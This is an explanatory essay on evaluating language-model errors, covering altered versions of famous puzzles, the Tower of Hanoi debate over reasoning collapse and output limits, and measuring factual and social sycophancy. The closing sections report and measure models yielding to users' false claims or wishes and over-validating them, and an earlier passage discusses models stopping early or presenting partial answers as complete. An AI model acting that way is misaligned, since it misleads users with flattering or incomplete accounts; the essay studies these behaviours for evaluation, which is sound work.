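In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved almost all the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o only 29.5%. Longer reasoning seems to help. o3, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what the same models can do with it.

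These scores don't measure how often small changes mislead models in general, because Malek and colleagues instructed the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another change if the models didn't.

Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. But the puzzle also includes the conditions that a bridge is the only way across and that the dog didn't use one, so no answer fits every sentence. Fascendini and colleagues found that their planned key was too strict, because some altered riddles still had a valid trick answer. For instance, a horse named Sunday can leave town on a Monday. Their 50.7% figure already counts such answers as correct.

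### A repaired typo or a failure to read

Suppose a model is given an altered version of a famous puzzle and answers that three hungry lions are harmless, or uses a cowboy's horse to explain something that no longer needs explaining. It may have detected the change but treated it as a typo, as people do with misprints. It may have recognized the famous puzzle and missed the change. Or it may have read the puzzle correctly and reasoned badly.

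Evidence that a model remembers the original riddle doesn't show whether it took the change for a typo or overlooked it, since someone who knows a riddle by heart is more likely to do either. Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each original riddle and had them continue it word for word. For each standard deviation increase in a model's recall of an original, its odds of answering the altered version correctly fell by about a quarter. Good recall doesn't make failure inevitable, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the originals almost word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered riddles.

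Individual answers can be more informative. In one classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the probability of a collision is 3/4. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. One model wrote that it was interpreting this as picking a direction at random, and answered 3/4. It had clearly read the words, but nobody can choose at random from one option, so a careful person might reinterpret them the same way. The model's answer is probably not an error, even though it doesn't match the answer key.

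Another classic puzzle asks which of three rooms is safest. The answer is the room whose lions haven't eaten in three years, because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed this to three days. One model still chose the lions' room, on the grounds that after three days without food or water they would be dead or extremely weak. Its answer repeated the new figure, so it had neither overlooked the change nor corrected it back to years. It kept the old conclusion and gave a bad reason for it, which is an error in reasoning.

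Malek and colleagues also altered the Linda problem by adding a sentence stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 chose bank teller. It explained the conjunction rule and listed the two options from the "classic form" of the puzzle, although the altered version contains no conjunction. Assuming that o1 was correcting a typo doesn't explain this answer well, because the user would have had to add a whole sentence and drop half of an option by accident.

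Fascendini and colleagues consider the defense that riddle-like questions usually need a trick, so looking for one is a sensible bet. They reply that the models still didn't check whether the particular question needed one. This seems right for the cowboy question. "How is this possible?" does hint at a puzzle, but the story of a man who stays one night and leaves on Monday needs no correction. A model that suspects a typo can also say so briefly and answer the question as written. The experiment gave models little chance to do this, because the prompt required "one definitive answer" and the grading instructions gave no credit for responses with more than one.

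### Four tests of a model's construal

The easiest test is to have the model restate the puzzle in its own words before solving it. If the cowboy leaves on Sunday in the restatement, the model has missed the change. If he leaves on Monday and the model adds that this is probably a mistake, it has corrected a supposed typo. If he leaves on Monday and the model answers with the horse's name without comment, its reasoning is more likely at fault.

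A model can also copy a detail without using it, so it helps to ask a question that depends on the detail, such as how many nights the cowboy stayed. The evaluator should compare the results with runs that don't ask for a restatement, since restating a puzzle draws attention to its wording and may prevent the misreading the evaluator wants to observe.

Next, the evaluator can remove the rival reading. For the Linda problem, this means adding "whether or not" or presenting each statement in its own conversation. For an altered puzzle, it means telling a different story with the same structure, so that the model can't fall back on a famous original. Malek and colleagues did this for 64 unpuzzles, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model improved, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%, so the resemblance to the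 originals seems to have hidden some of what the models could do.

The size of the improvement is less reliable. The researchers had models write the new stories and rejected any story that its own writer couldn't solve. This favored the new versions, while the unpuzzles were chosen because models failed them. For o3, the improvement was about three puzzles. An evaluator can avoid this bias by finalizing the new stories before any model tries to solve them. Even then, a better score on the new story won't show whether the model had corrected a supposed typo in the unpuzzle or failed to read it, because neither problem arises without a famous original.

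To tell whether the model corrected a suspected typo or read carelessly, the evaluator can add a sentence such as "The wording below is exactly as intended." This removes the reason to correct a typo, so if the model gives the same wrong answer, typo repair is a poor explanation. If it now answers correctly, the added sentence may only have made it read more closely, so the evaluator should use "Read the question carefully" instead in some runs. Typo repair is the better explanation if only the sentence about the wording helps. The evaluator should also test each sentence on the original puzzles, in case it makes the model take everything literally.

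Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something similar on five open models. Their prompt told the models not to use memorized solutions or assume standard interpretations. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best model reached only 56.4%. If the models followed the instruction, typo repair explains only a small part of their failures. We can't tell how much of the gain came from that instruction, because the same prompt also told the models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer.

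The last test is to compare the model with people. If most people make the same mistake, the wording probably caused it. Fascendini and colleagues' participants solved 80.5% of the altered riddles, so most of the riddles were clear enough. But they solved only about half of the originals, and the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a typo. To learn whether a careful reader would treat the change as a typo and correct it, an evaluator should test people who know the famous version and give them the same instructions as the model.

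### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning. We can use it to tell how a model understood the task only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer.

Written reasoning is most useful when it contains details that the model needed for its answer. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 calculated with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so it had registered the change. It then used the original puzzle's method of finding a quantity that no meeting can change. With $P$ purple and $Y$ yellow chameleons, the remainder when $P + 2Y$ is divided by 3 never changes. It starts at 0, and of the three possible endings, only all maroon also gives 0.

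From this, o1 concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon. That is true, but the argument only rules out the other two endings. It doesn't show that any series of meetings leads to this one. Scoring only the final answer would not have revealed this gap, and a reader who saw the old method might have wrongly concluded that o1 had misread the puzzle.

If a model openly states its repair, as in the ant puzzle, that is also good evidence that it noticed the wording. We learn much less when a model says nothing about it. Another model treated each ant as flipping a coin to choose between clockwise and counterclockwise, and didn't mention the puzzle's odd instruction. It could equally well have repaired the instruction silently or failed to read it.

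A language model produces its output from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced that answer. Fascendini and colleagues asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, with no extended reasoning beforehand. Their classification of answers as literal or inventive reasonably describes what the models wrote, but it is weaker evidence of how the models reached their answers.

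Models sometimes give little reasoning to examine. When Malek and colleagues had people check models' solutions for material carried over from the original puzzles, they left out o3 and DeepSeek R1 because those models often gave only a final answer. Of o1's 97 solutions, 38 contained such material, and 22 of those were wrong answers that almost reproduced the original solution.

Having another model read the reasoning saves time but adds errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes in reasoning steps, and its labels matched the human annotators' labels 71% of the time, whereas the annotators agreed with one another about 91% of the time.

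An evaluator can test a model's stated reading of a task by removing the reason the model gives for it. If a model writes that "Monday" must be a typo, the evaluator can run the riddle again with a note that Monday is correct. If the model's answer depended on the supposed typo, it should now give the literal answer. If it still answers that the horse's name is Sunday and offers a new justification, the supposed typo probably didn't produce the answer.

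## Separating lapses and resource limits from faulty reasoning

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it understood the question and the answer key is right. It may have had a lapse, hit a resource limit, or reasoned by a bad rule. The easiest way to start telling these causes apart is to ask the same question again.

### What repeated runs can show

Suppose a model answers two four-option questions 50 times each, in a new conversation every time. It misses the first question three times and gives a different wrong answer each time. It misses the second 46 times, always with the same wrong answer.

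The three misses look like lapses, since the model nearly always gets the question right and doesn't tend toward any particular mistake. The 46 misses can't be lapses, but a misreading, a resource limit or a faulty rule could each produce them. All three recur, so another 50 runs wouldn't help the evaluator tell them apart. The evaluator has to change something about the task, such as its wording or how much room the model has to work in. A faulty rule should produce the predicted mistake on new questions. For example, a model that ignores base rates should still ignore them when the disease and the numbers are different.

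A few runs aren't enough to find rare lapses. If a model misses a question 6% of the time, ten runs have a 54% chance of showing no miss, while 50 runs have a 5% chance. The temperature setting also matters because it controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely token at every step, so a slip tends to recur in every run and look like a fixed error. It is better to test with the settings that users get, and to vary details that shouldn't affect the answer.

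### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a way to put numbers on this difference. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

This applies to a four-option question if each answer is written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer.

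| Behavior over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 3 of 50, three different answers | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 96% |
| Wrong in 46 of 50, same answer | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.15 | 8% |
| Guesses evenly among the four options | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

Not every scattered error is a lapse, as the last row shows. A model that has no reliable way to find the right answer may guess, and its answers then vary from run to run, but its errors aren't exceptions to what it usually does.

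*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally using at least 30 answers per question on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since this might have been because hard questions take more reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller variance share on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

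Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but didn't change bias. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of lapses but not of recurring errors, so it can help tell the two apart as well as correct for lapses.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An evaluator should be more careful when interpreting errors on a single question. In the science and general-knowledge tests, the example questions in the prompt changed from run to run, so part of the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt. Bias also depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong and the model gives the right answer every time, all of its measured error is bias.

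### Correlated errors in people

Psychologists can't check for random slips by giving a person the same puzzle 50 times, because people remember it, so Stanovich and West compared people's performance across different puzzles. If every deviation were a random slip, a student who failed Wason's card task would be no more likely than anyone else to fail a different task, and the correlations between tasks would be close to zero. They found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 among tasks that included Wason's cards, judging syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and weighing a friend's story against a large survey. Random slips can't explain these correlations, though they probably lowered them.

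The researchers then asked how much a shortage of mental capacity could explain departures from the standard answers. In a study of more than 500 students, a composite score on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.547 with SAT scores, which means that SAT scores account for roughly 30% (0.547 squared) of the variance in the composite. That leaves room for other causes, such as how willing people are to think a problem through. Some students of modest ability also gave the standard answer on each task, so the capacity it required can't have been rare. For overconfidence, the correlation with ability was negligible. Even the 30% may overstate the role of capacity, since students who test well may also be better at guessing what a tester means.

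### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about resource limits in language models began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.

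To move $N$ disks, one has to move the top $N-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then put the $N-1$ back on top. The number of moves is therefore twice the number for $N-1$ disks plus one, which works out to

$$2^N - 1$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and reached zero with more. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

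In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the tests had mistaken limits on output length for failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes some 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. In one replication, a model described the pattern and stopped "to avoid making this too long". When asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models did very well. However, Lawsen ran few trials, and a model could reproduce the standard program from its training data without being able to carry out the steps itself.

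The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, because the full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. Lawsen corrected this, acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the real limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that with eight disks the first illegal move comes at around move 40 of 255. A decision to keep the answer short wouldn't by itself explain an illegal move.

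Lawsen's other main objection was stronger. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple team had scored models as failing it. A model that offered an illegal plan did make an error, but it would get the same zero as a model that correctly said the puzzle can't be solved. The revised paper drops these cases and points out that the models mostly failed with just three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

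Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only solvable river crossings. Puzzle size was evidently a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few plans work.

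In one Tower of Hanoi experiment, researchers asked a model for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. No response had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers concluded that output length wasn't the whole problem and that the model had a real weakness in reasoning. The first conclusion follows from the experiment, but the second is less secure, because solving eight disks took 255 moves and one slip in any response was enough to spoil the solution.

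### How small slips add up

Small errors can cause a sharp collapse in performance on a long task, but independent slips at a constant rate don't fully explain the collapse seen here. If a model solves the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time and has the same small, independent chance of slipping at each move, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle 78% of the time, far more often than the models did.

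Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that errors accumulate faster than this. A model has to pick out the few relevant tokens at each step, and it also gives slight weight to irrelevant ones. As the text grows, these small disturbances add up, until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$, and the number of directions in which a plausible error can go. With two such directions, the formula for a task of length $c$ reduces to

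$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this with independent slips. Both columns start from 97% at five disks, so they illustrate the two shapes and aren't measurements.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent slips | Accuracy with accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 57% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 19% |
| 8 | 255 | 78% | 5% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at each step, so the models didn't have to find the solution themselves. Accuracy still fell with length roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the collapse can happen without a failure to find the solution. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve and the formula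 failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

If this account is right, the Tower of Hanoi failures involve both lapses and a resource limit. Each wrong move is a lapse because a new run would probably go wrong somewhere else, but the inability to finish a long list recurs every time, which makes it a resource limit. An evaluator who records only whether the final answer was correct will see a model fail 50 times out of 50 and may suspect a faulty rule. Recording where each run first goes wrong would distinguish these failures from those caused by a faulty rule.

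The account also suggests a repair. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model make one move per prompt, so that noise couldn't build up, and took repeated votes on each move until one candidate was ahead by $k$ votes. If the model is right with probability $p$ and has only one tempting alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

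$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of four votes, this gives about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake. The system did complete more than a million steps without a mistake, using fairly small models that don't reason at length.

Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. If $p$ is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to about 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. The researchers gave models the solution strategy and measured accuracy at every step. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. In large versions of Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the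 time at a few, where votes converged on the same wrong move.

The model saw only the current position and had to write one move, so those errors are neither lapses nor the result of a long output. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain them. Having the model write out eight moves at a time often corrected the errors, apparently because a bad move leads to visible trouble later. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 16 checkers of each color, which takes 288 moves.

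Newer models also get further without such help, though unevenly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete collapse on the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it solved logic problems up to the sixth level. They regard an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But their formula for compounding errors predicts a steep fall for any imperfect solver. Their "collapse" category also combines unreadable formatting with unfinished answers, which have different causes.

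None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the eight-disk threshold describes models from 2025 and doesn't establish a current limit. If a model is allowed to write and run a program, the puzzle has been easy for some time.

### Demands that the test adds

Whether a 255-move list is a fair test depends on what the tester wants to measure. In 2024, the cognitive scientists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied an idea from child psychology to this problem. A young child may understand something and still fail a test of it because of auxiliary task demands, which are extra requirements such as following long instructions or putting an answer into words.

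Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability in language models. For instance, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is more demanding than checking whether it gives the grammatical version a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training. These models are old now, but the point about method still holds. A low score may reflect the added demands of the test rather than a lack of the ability, and a difference between two models may partly be a difference in how well they handle those demands.

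When researchers want to know whether a model understands the Tower of Hanoi, writing out every move is an auxiliary demand, and a short program or a single well-chosen move is a better test. Writing out every move is the ability in question if they want to know whether the model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes. Apple's researchers defended their ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam that requires integration by hand. The comparison is reasonable for a test of execution, but it doesn't support the conclusion that a model that fails can't reason.

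### When a cheap answer is the right one

Some deviations that look like limits may be sensible ways to save time and computation. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed the resource-rational view, on which a good reasoner picks the procedure that best balances the value of its answers against the computation it requires. Suppose a quick method is right 90% of the time with almost no delay, and a careful one is right 99% of the time but loses 2 points through delay. If a mistake loses 10 points, the quick method is better because it loses 1 point on average and the careful one loses 2.1. If a mistake loses 100 points, the careful method is better because it loses 3 points on average and the quick one loses 10.

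This is a cognitive norm, so it can justify the way a model reached an answer without making the answer correct. The exception is a task that asks for an approximation. If a user wants to know roughly how many moves a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes, "about a thousand" is a correct answer, and a page of calculation would be worse.

Resource rationality might also explain why the models Apple tested wrote less reasoning on puzzles they were going to fail, since more effort would have been wasted. But whether stopping early is rational depends on whose interests count. The developer saves money when a model stops early, while the user has to deal with a wrong answer. A short answer is resource-rational for the user only if the user would have accepted that tradeoff.

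### When a limit excuses the model

A limit can completely excuse a model's failure if the tester imposed it and no correct answer fits within it. Listing all 8,191 moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. A test that requires the full list in 64,000 tokens is as faulty as one that requires a solution to an unsolvable river-crossing puzzle. The model should say that the list won't fit, and the tester would be wrong to count that response as an error.

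If the limit belongs to the model, it counts only against a finding of faulty reasoning, and only when the evaluator has shown that easing the limit corrects the answer. The long Tower of Hanoi lists meet this condition, since models that couldn't produce the whole list could make the moves one at a time, but the hard steps in Checkers Jumping don't, because the errors persisted even when each response was a single move.

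A solution that breaks the rules at move 40 is useless to a user who needed the list of moves, whether noise or a bad rule caused the error, so it still counts as a failure. The reported success rate should come from the setup that users have. If voting would raise a model's accuracy from 5% to 99% but the product returns a single answer, the reported rate should be 5%.

A model can do less harm by disclosing where it stopped. If it gives 100 correct moves with a note that the list is incomplete, the user can ask for the rest or for a program. Presenting the same 100 moves as the full solution is a second error, which a shortage of space hardly excuses because the warning would have taken only a sentence.

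## Judging agreement with a user

A user's claim is evidence, and new evidence sometimes justifies a new answer. If a model answers a question correctly and then switches to B after the user replies "I think it's B", the switch may be justified. Many tests would still count it as sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

Factual sycophancy means adopting a user's false claim because the model gave the user's assertion more weight than it warranted as evidence. An update is warranted if the evidence available at the time justifies changing the answer, whether or not the new answer is true. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to work out how much the user's claim should have changed the model's confidence in its answer.

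### How much a user's word is worth

Take a question with two options. The model is 90% sure of A, and a user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says B. If A is correct, the chance that this user says B is 30%, and if B is correct, it is 70%. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A \mid \text{user says B}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

The model should keep A but be less sure of it. Switching to B is an error, and so is staying at 90%. A test that records only the chosen letter will detect only the first error. If the user were right 90% of the time, the two opinions would cancel out and leave the model at 50%, so the model should switch only if the user is right more than 90% of the time.

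The calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose instead that both have relied on the same misleading website, and that the user is also wrong in three quarters of the cases where the model is wrong. Out of 100 questions, only the model is wrong on 2.5 and only the user is wrong on 22.5. The model is therefore right in 90% of their disagreements, so the user's disagreement shouldn't change its confidence.

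A user who repeats a claim without a new reason adds little or no evidence to the first message. If a model treated the claim as new evidence each time, its confidence in its own answer would fall from 90% to 79%, then to 62%, and at the third repetition to 41%, where it would switch to the user's answer.

### Whether it matters that the claim is the user's

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the prompt, and that factual sycophancy is the case where they give too much weight to a user's bare assertion. On this view, the common explanation of sycophancy, that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval, overstates the user's role.

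The study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). It took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added support for a wrong option. This support was either a sentence attributing the wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or several independent sources, or a result from a lookup tool. Apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. Still, the models followed the user more often than they followed an acquaintance with no credentials.

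The models also followed a source more often when told that it was right 90% of the time than when told 50% or 20%. Following the source was not necessarily an error, even though all of its claims were false, because a model that is 80% sure of its answer should switch if a source with a 90% record disagrees. In another experiment, the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong answer. When models changed their answers, they more often sided with whichever seemed more trustworthy, usually the outside source.

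To find out whether models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could reply, and in the other only a private grader would see it. In both, the researchers told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim moved the models by about the same amount in both conditions. To check whether the models had ignored the instructions, the researchers added a second choice whose best option depended on whether the user would see the response, and asked the models directly who would receive it.

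This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, because training for approval could produce a habit of agreeing that persists even without an audience.

One of the paper's results fits its account less well. In tests on two small open models, some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". Qwen2.5-7B gave way to wishes in about 74% of cases, compared with 51% when users stated a belief or a doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two rates were almost equal, at 58% and 57%. A wish is no evidence that B is true, so giving it too much weight as evidence can't be the whole explanation. The models may have taken the wish as an instruction to answer B, but that would be closer to accommodating the user than to weighing evidence.

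The most important result for an evaluator comes from a test in which, for half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the prompt endorsed the right one.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of what credible sources told it. These averages don't show which model's updates were closer to what was warranted. With equal numbers of true and false claims, a model that always accepted them and one that never did would each get half the answers right.

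A further experiment suggests that it is hard to remove sycophancy without also making a model less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights (a tiny fraction of the numbers that make up a model) that supported sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and set them to zero. The model then gave way to users in about 38% of cases, down from 57%, and its general abilities barely changed. But it also moved less than half as far as before toward correct answers from reliable sources, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

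### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct. They reason that credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can be right, so judging by outcomes would hold a model responsible for information it didn't have.

In the two-option example, A is correct in about 79 of 100 such disagreements. A model that switches to B every time will be right about 21 times, and scoring by outcomes would count those lucky switches as good updates. A test in which the user is always wrong has the opposite fault, because a model can get a perfect score by never switching.

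This standard applies to the change, not to the final answer. If the model rightly stays with A but the truth is B, its answer is still wrong by the task norm. The error came from what the model knew or how it first reasoned, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute it to the model's response to the user.

### Measuring a model against its own probabilities

Real conversations rarely supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gets them from the model itself. For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, it prompts the model for the probability of $X$ before learning $E$, the probability of $E$ if $X$ is true, and the probability of $E$ if $X$ is false. From these three answers, Bayes' rule gives the probability $P^*$ that the model should assign to $X$ after learning $E$.

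The model also gives a direct estimate of the probability of $X$ given $E$. Bayesian error is the root-mean-square gap between this estimate and $P^*$ over many questions.

Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a negotiation ending in a deal. It assigns an offer of free delivery a probability of 60% if there will be a deal and 20% if there won't. After learning of the offer, it should raise the chance of a deal to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or about 67%. If its new estimate is 55%, it has under-updated by about 12 percentage points.

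Atwell and colleagues asked models for the final probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The third party serves as a control, since anyone's opinion might be evidence. On their main measures, all the models they report moved further toward the prediction when it came from the user than when it came from the third party. The difference ranged from small for Claude Haiku 4.5 to large for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

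The effect of user pressure on Bayesian error depended on whether the model had under-updated or over-updated. If the user in the negotiation example says "I believe they'll agree" and the model goes from 55% to 65%, it moves closer to the 67% that its own figures imply. Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion, because the social pressure happens to offset the model's under-updating. With GPT-4o mini, user pressure reduced the error by 0.104 where the model had under-updated and increased it by 0.097 where the model had over-updated. Overall, the error fell by only 0.012, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed both effects.

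Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the comparison covers cases in which the model moved toward the user's opinion. Moving higher had to increase the error if the model's probability was already too high, and had to reduce it if the probability was too low, unless the model overshot by a long way. The experiment adds a measurement of how large these movements are.

The target $P^*$ also reflects the evidence $E$ but gives no weight to the user's opinion. If the user has watched the negotiators for a week, a move from 67% to 75% may be warranted, but *BASIL* counts it as an increase in error. And since the method tests only coherence, a model with absurd starting probabilities can have no Bayesian error.

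### When the prior or the user's reliability is unknown

An evaluator can estimate a model's initial confidence (its prior) by repeating the question. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this up to 100 times per question in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They then had the model choose among four of the original ten options, offered a further option that was always wrong, and asked it to decide between its choice and the new option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5% of cases where its earlier answers had all agreed and in 21.9% of other cases. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of switch pure sycophancy and the second uncertainty-driven conformity.

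This distinction is useful, but a model's consistency shouldn't be treated as certainty, because a model can repeat a mistake 100 times. If it is right on 85% of the questions it answers the same way in every run, 85% is a better prior than 100%. The label "pure sycophancy" can also be wrong. In one version of the test, the new option was the wrong answer that the model had chosen most often in the earlier runs. A model that had chosen it every time would be returning to its own first answer, but its switch would count as sycophancy.

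The user's reliability is harder to estimate. Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched answers more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. They regard this partly as a weakness, although an expert's opinion is better evidence than a stranger's. They also suggest that a system for physicians should yield more readily than one for patients. That seems right for drug interactions, but reliability also depends on the claim, and patients usually know best where they feel pain.

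In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) avoid the problem by choosing questions on which the user's opinion should count for almost nothing. Their 349 claims cover questions such as whether social media makes adolescents more anxious, where a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. They also removed prompts that offered new evidence. Two other models judged how strongly each prompt and each response supported the claim. The score is the slope of the response's support on the prompt's, in log-odds, times 100. At a score of 20, a model's expressed support moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, scores for leading models in August 2026 ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

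Zero is the right score only if the user's opinion is uninformative. In the two-option example, the user's 70% reliability should lower the model's log-odds for A from 2.20 to 1.35. A model that ignored the user would get the ideal score of zero, but its log-odds would be wrong. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test.

If nobody can supply the missing figures, the evaluator can ask what they would have to be to justify the switch. Abandoning an answer held with 90% confidence is justified only if the user is right more than 90% of the time. If no careful person would assume that an anonymous user is that reliable on graduate economics, the switch is an error. But if the model was 60% sure and the user's reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%, both staying and switching are defensible. The evaluator should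 then report that the answer changed without calling the change sycophantic.

We can make some comparisons without the figures. For the same question and claim, a model shouldn't follow a source that has been right 50% of the time more often than one that has been right 90% of the time. A user's wishes also shouldn't change a factual answer. Shapira and colleagues offer no general rule for intermediate cases, such as when a user sounds confident or claims expertise. They say the weight these signals deserve depends on the role we want the system to play and on the stakes.

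### Advice, praise and moral disputes

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of sycophancy to the many requests that have no factual answer to check against. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in an interaction. When asked for personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for people. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses, compared with 60% for people.

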